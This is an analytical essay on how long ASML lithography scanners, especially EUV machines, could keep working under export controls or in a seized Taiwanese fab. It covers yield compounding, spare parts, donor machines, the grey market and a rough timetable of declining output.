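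An F-14 with a dead radar could still fly, and Russian airlines reportedly kept flying with out-of-date navigation data. A scanner has less room for faults because its light source, optics, stage and sensors must all work together on the same spot. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues write in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that EUV scanners must hold tolerances often smaller than an atom. The finished layers have slightly more leeway. ASML's 2019 specification allowed an alignment error of less than 1.4 nm (about the width of six silicon atoms) between layers printed on the same machine, and less than 2.0 nm for different machines.

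A working chip needs every layer to be good, so small losses multiply:

yield = (share of chips that survive each layer)^(number of layers)

If 99 percent of chips survive each of 60 layers, about 55 percent work at the end, but if 98 percent survive each layer, only about 30 percent do. For 90 percent to make it through all 60, a fab needs about 99.8 percent to survive each layer.

A modest drift is enough to cause such losses. Suppose a fab's alignment errors follow a bell curve, and its chips tolerate errors of up to three standard deviations. The table shows the effect of a wider spread of errors.

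| Increase in the spread of errors | Chips that survive each layer | Yield with 20 critical layers | Yield with 60 critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 98.8% | 78% | 47% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 39% | 6% |

Many layers of a real chip are coarse, so the column for 20 critical layers is the more realistic one. The fab can also reduce its losses by measuring a wafer before etching it and, if the pattern is out of place, stripping off the film and printing again. This uses scanner time but saves the chips, as long as the measuring machines work. The fab can also move a drifting scanner to coarser layers, though this helps less with an EUV scanner, since ordinary DUV machines can already print those layers.

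### Stocks, donors, copies and middlemen

The methods that kept jets flying work on scanners only under certain conditions, and most of those conditions are weaker for EUV.

| Method | What it needs | Old DUV scanners | Immersion scanners | EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Parts that store well and wear predictably | Good | Good for a year or more | Limited |
| Rationed use | Wear that depends on use, and an owner who can accept less output | Good | Good | Fair |
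| Stripping | Many similar machines, and parts that are easy to recalibrate | Good | Good | Fair, for some parts |
| Copying | Parts that reveal how their maker made them | Fair | Poor for optics and sensors | Very poor |
| Grey market | Many other owners | Good | Fair | Very poor |

Stockpiling spare parts works well for the laser in an immersion scanner because its maintenance is predictable. A fab that had just serviced the laser and had parts for two more services could run it for about three years. Random faults are harder to prepare for. Suppliers provide about 80 percent of what goes into ASML's machines, so a fab that wanted a spare for every part would have to buy from a very large number of companies.

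Fabs also rely on sending parts back for repair. ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, and an embargo would interrupt that cycle, just as closing a workshop would strand an air force's radars. But ASML has repair centres in South Korea, Taiwan and China, as well as in the United States and the Netherlands, according to TrendForce. Its planned Beijing centre was to replace an older one, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*, so technicians in China already had experience with repairs. Neither report lists which parts each centre can repair.

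Rationing a scanner's use helps preserve parts that wear with use, such as the laser. Other parts age even when the machine is idle, as they do in Iran's jets, and a scanner that has stood idle needs recalibration. Rationing is a poor choice for a commercial fab because its fixed costs are huge, but it might suit a government that wanted a small number of valuable chips.

How useful it is to strip idle machines for parts depends on how the parts fail. If circuit boards fail at random, nine idle scanners can supply boards to a tenth for a long time. Collector mirrors, however, all wear out with use. If 100 EUV scanners have mirrors that last 15 months and are on average halfway through their lives, the mirrors have 750 machine-months left in total. The owner can run all 100 scanners for seven or eight months, or 25 of them for two and a half years, but swapping mirrors does not increase that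 total.

The need for recalibration also limits how far plants can strip one scanner to repair another. Engineers can swap a collector mirror within a working day, but moving a set of projection optics would be more like rebuilding the scanner. Even with ASML's engineers doing the work, a new EUV machine can take up to six months from the arrival of its parts to calibrated use, according to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2020).

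It is harder to judge how much engineers can learn about copying a machine that its maker no longer supports. Gilli and colleagues think that access to an EUV scanner would help Chinese engineers copy some components and understand parts of the design. They doubt that the engineers would also gain ASML's experience of making the whole system work, its relationships with suppliers or its maintenance skills.

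@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years of work in lithography, is more worried. In *Lithography War*, the author argues that a service ban would leave about 350 immersion scanners in China for local firms to repair and copy part by part. Those firms could also gain access to machine data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the fabs can't see.

Both accounts treat experience as more valuable than hardware, but they differ over whether an abandoned scanner would provide it. Chinese engineers would first have to get at the data and then work out which readings mattered, which would probably take years. What they learned could help them design a future scanner, but it would come too late for a fab whose scanner failed this month. According to Chiu, China's own immersion scanners aren't ready for production, so they couldn't yet replace the failed one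 either. Chiu favours tighter limits on servicing, while @lithos_graphein opposes a ban.

A fab has even more reason than an airline to pay grey-market prices. ASML's *Customer support* says a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. At 2,000 euros a minute, a day's stoppage would cost almost 3 million euros.

Immersion scanners have many possible sellers. ChinaTalk says that restricted and unrestricted models share most of their spare parts, so enforcement depends on knowing where each part goes. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs may already be upgrading some older DUV machines through the grey market.

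Parts for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners are closer to F-14 parts, because only a handful of companies own the scanners and ASML knows where it delivered each one. Even this trade may not be completely closed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one EUV machine had reached China, according to Gilli and colleagues. ASML denied it, and Washington had published no evidence by late July.

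All five methods also need skilled people. ASML says it has around 10,000 customer support employees, or roughly two for every machine in use at the end of 2022. Fabs have their own equipment engineers, who are used to being able to call ASML about faults they can't fix.

### A Taiwanese fab taken largely intact

The best-known statement about a seized fab is still from 2022, when TSMC chairman Mark Liu said that force would make the company's factories "not operable". He did not say how quickly they would stop. TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"* reports that a senior Chinese government economist had already said that June that China should take TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

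Later statements are not much more precise about how long the tools would run without service. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV scanners remotely. Evertiq's summary of the report added that the scanners would stop working without their specialist technicians anyway, but gave no timescale. ChinaTalk cited experts on the MATCH Act who expected China's advanced tools to be inoperable within a year of losing service. That estimate is for fabs in peacetime, with power, chemicals and staff, so tools in a seized fab would probably fail sooner.

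Liu's claim is more plausible for a leading-edge fab as a whole than for every machine in it, because one missing step can stop the entire line. The claim is too strong if it means that every machine would stop at once. Russian plants have run old scanners for years under embargo, and ChinaTalk's account of immersion scanners suggests that many would run for months.

The intervals above suggest a rough timetable, assuming the fab has electricity, a supply of materials, enough local staff and scanners that nobody has disabled remotely. The fab could stop sooner if it lost any one of these.

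| Time after the seizure | Older DUV lines | Leading-edge lines with EUV |
|---|---|---|
| First days and weeks | Engineers restart and recalibrate the tools | The same work, but slower and with more risk to the optics |
| One to six months | Output could return to near normal | The fab could finish many of the wafers already in progress, with a falling yield |
| Six to eighteen months | Lasers need servicing, and mechanics start stripping some scanners | Collector mirrors dim, faults accumulate and fewer scanners stay within tolerance |
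| Several years | Many lines could still run, as in Zelenograd | A small output at best |

A seized fab could keep turning out chips for the first few months by finishing wafers already in progress, so its early output would be a poor guide to whether it could keep going. If a fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and each takes four months to finish, it has about 120,000 in progress on the day of the seizure. Running for one more month would finish up to 30,000 of them, but a new wafer would need the whole line to work for four months.

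### Why a seized fab might last longer

An invader that captured most of TSMC's EUV scanners could keep up a small output for much longer than the timetable suggests, provided that engineers could keep the running machines calibrated. It would have more machines to strip for parts than anyone else in the world, and it could also capture ASML's repair centre in Taiwan. If it ran only 10 of the 100 scanners in the earlier example, the shared stock of collector mirrors would last more than six years. Each running scanner would also have nine idle ones to supply circuit boards and sensors.

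China also has people who could help, both in its fabs and in the Shenzhen team. Optics were reportedly that team's main difficulty, and every captured EUV scanner would contain a working set from Zeiss. But each set can equip only one scanner, so reusing the optics might save damaged machines without increasing the total number of scanners. No Chinese fab is known to have used EUV in production, and TSMC's own engineers would have the most relevant experience.

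Older chips are a more dependable fallback. TSMC first made 7 nm chips with DUV alone and began using EUV only in 2019, on a later version of the process. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that Chinese firms have pushed DUV close to the 5 nm class, but with larger chips, lower yields and longer production times. Before a seized fab could make its newest designs this way, engineers would have to redesign the chips and order new masks, which would take many months. SMIC already makes 7 nm chips, so China would gain more capacity but little new capability.

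A government might also ignore the cost and keep a fab with a very low yield running, but the physical limits would remain. If yield falls from 55 to 11 percent, the fab must process five times as many wafers to make the same number of good chips, which puts five times as much wear on its scanners.

Even so, the remaining output could matter if the fab makes AI chips. Suppose it normally processes 30,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors on each and a yield of 55 percent, which gives about 990,000 good processors. If it later processes only a tenth as many wafers, at a yield of 30 percent, it still makes 54,000 a month. Finished AI systems also need memory chips and advanced packaging, which the invader would have to find elsewhere.

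Even ninety donor scanners would not help with a problem that affected every scanner at once, such as an expired software licence or a batch of impure tin.
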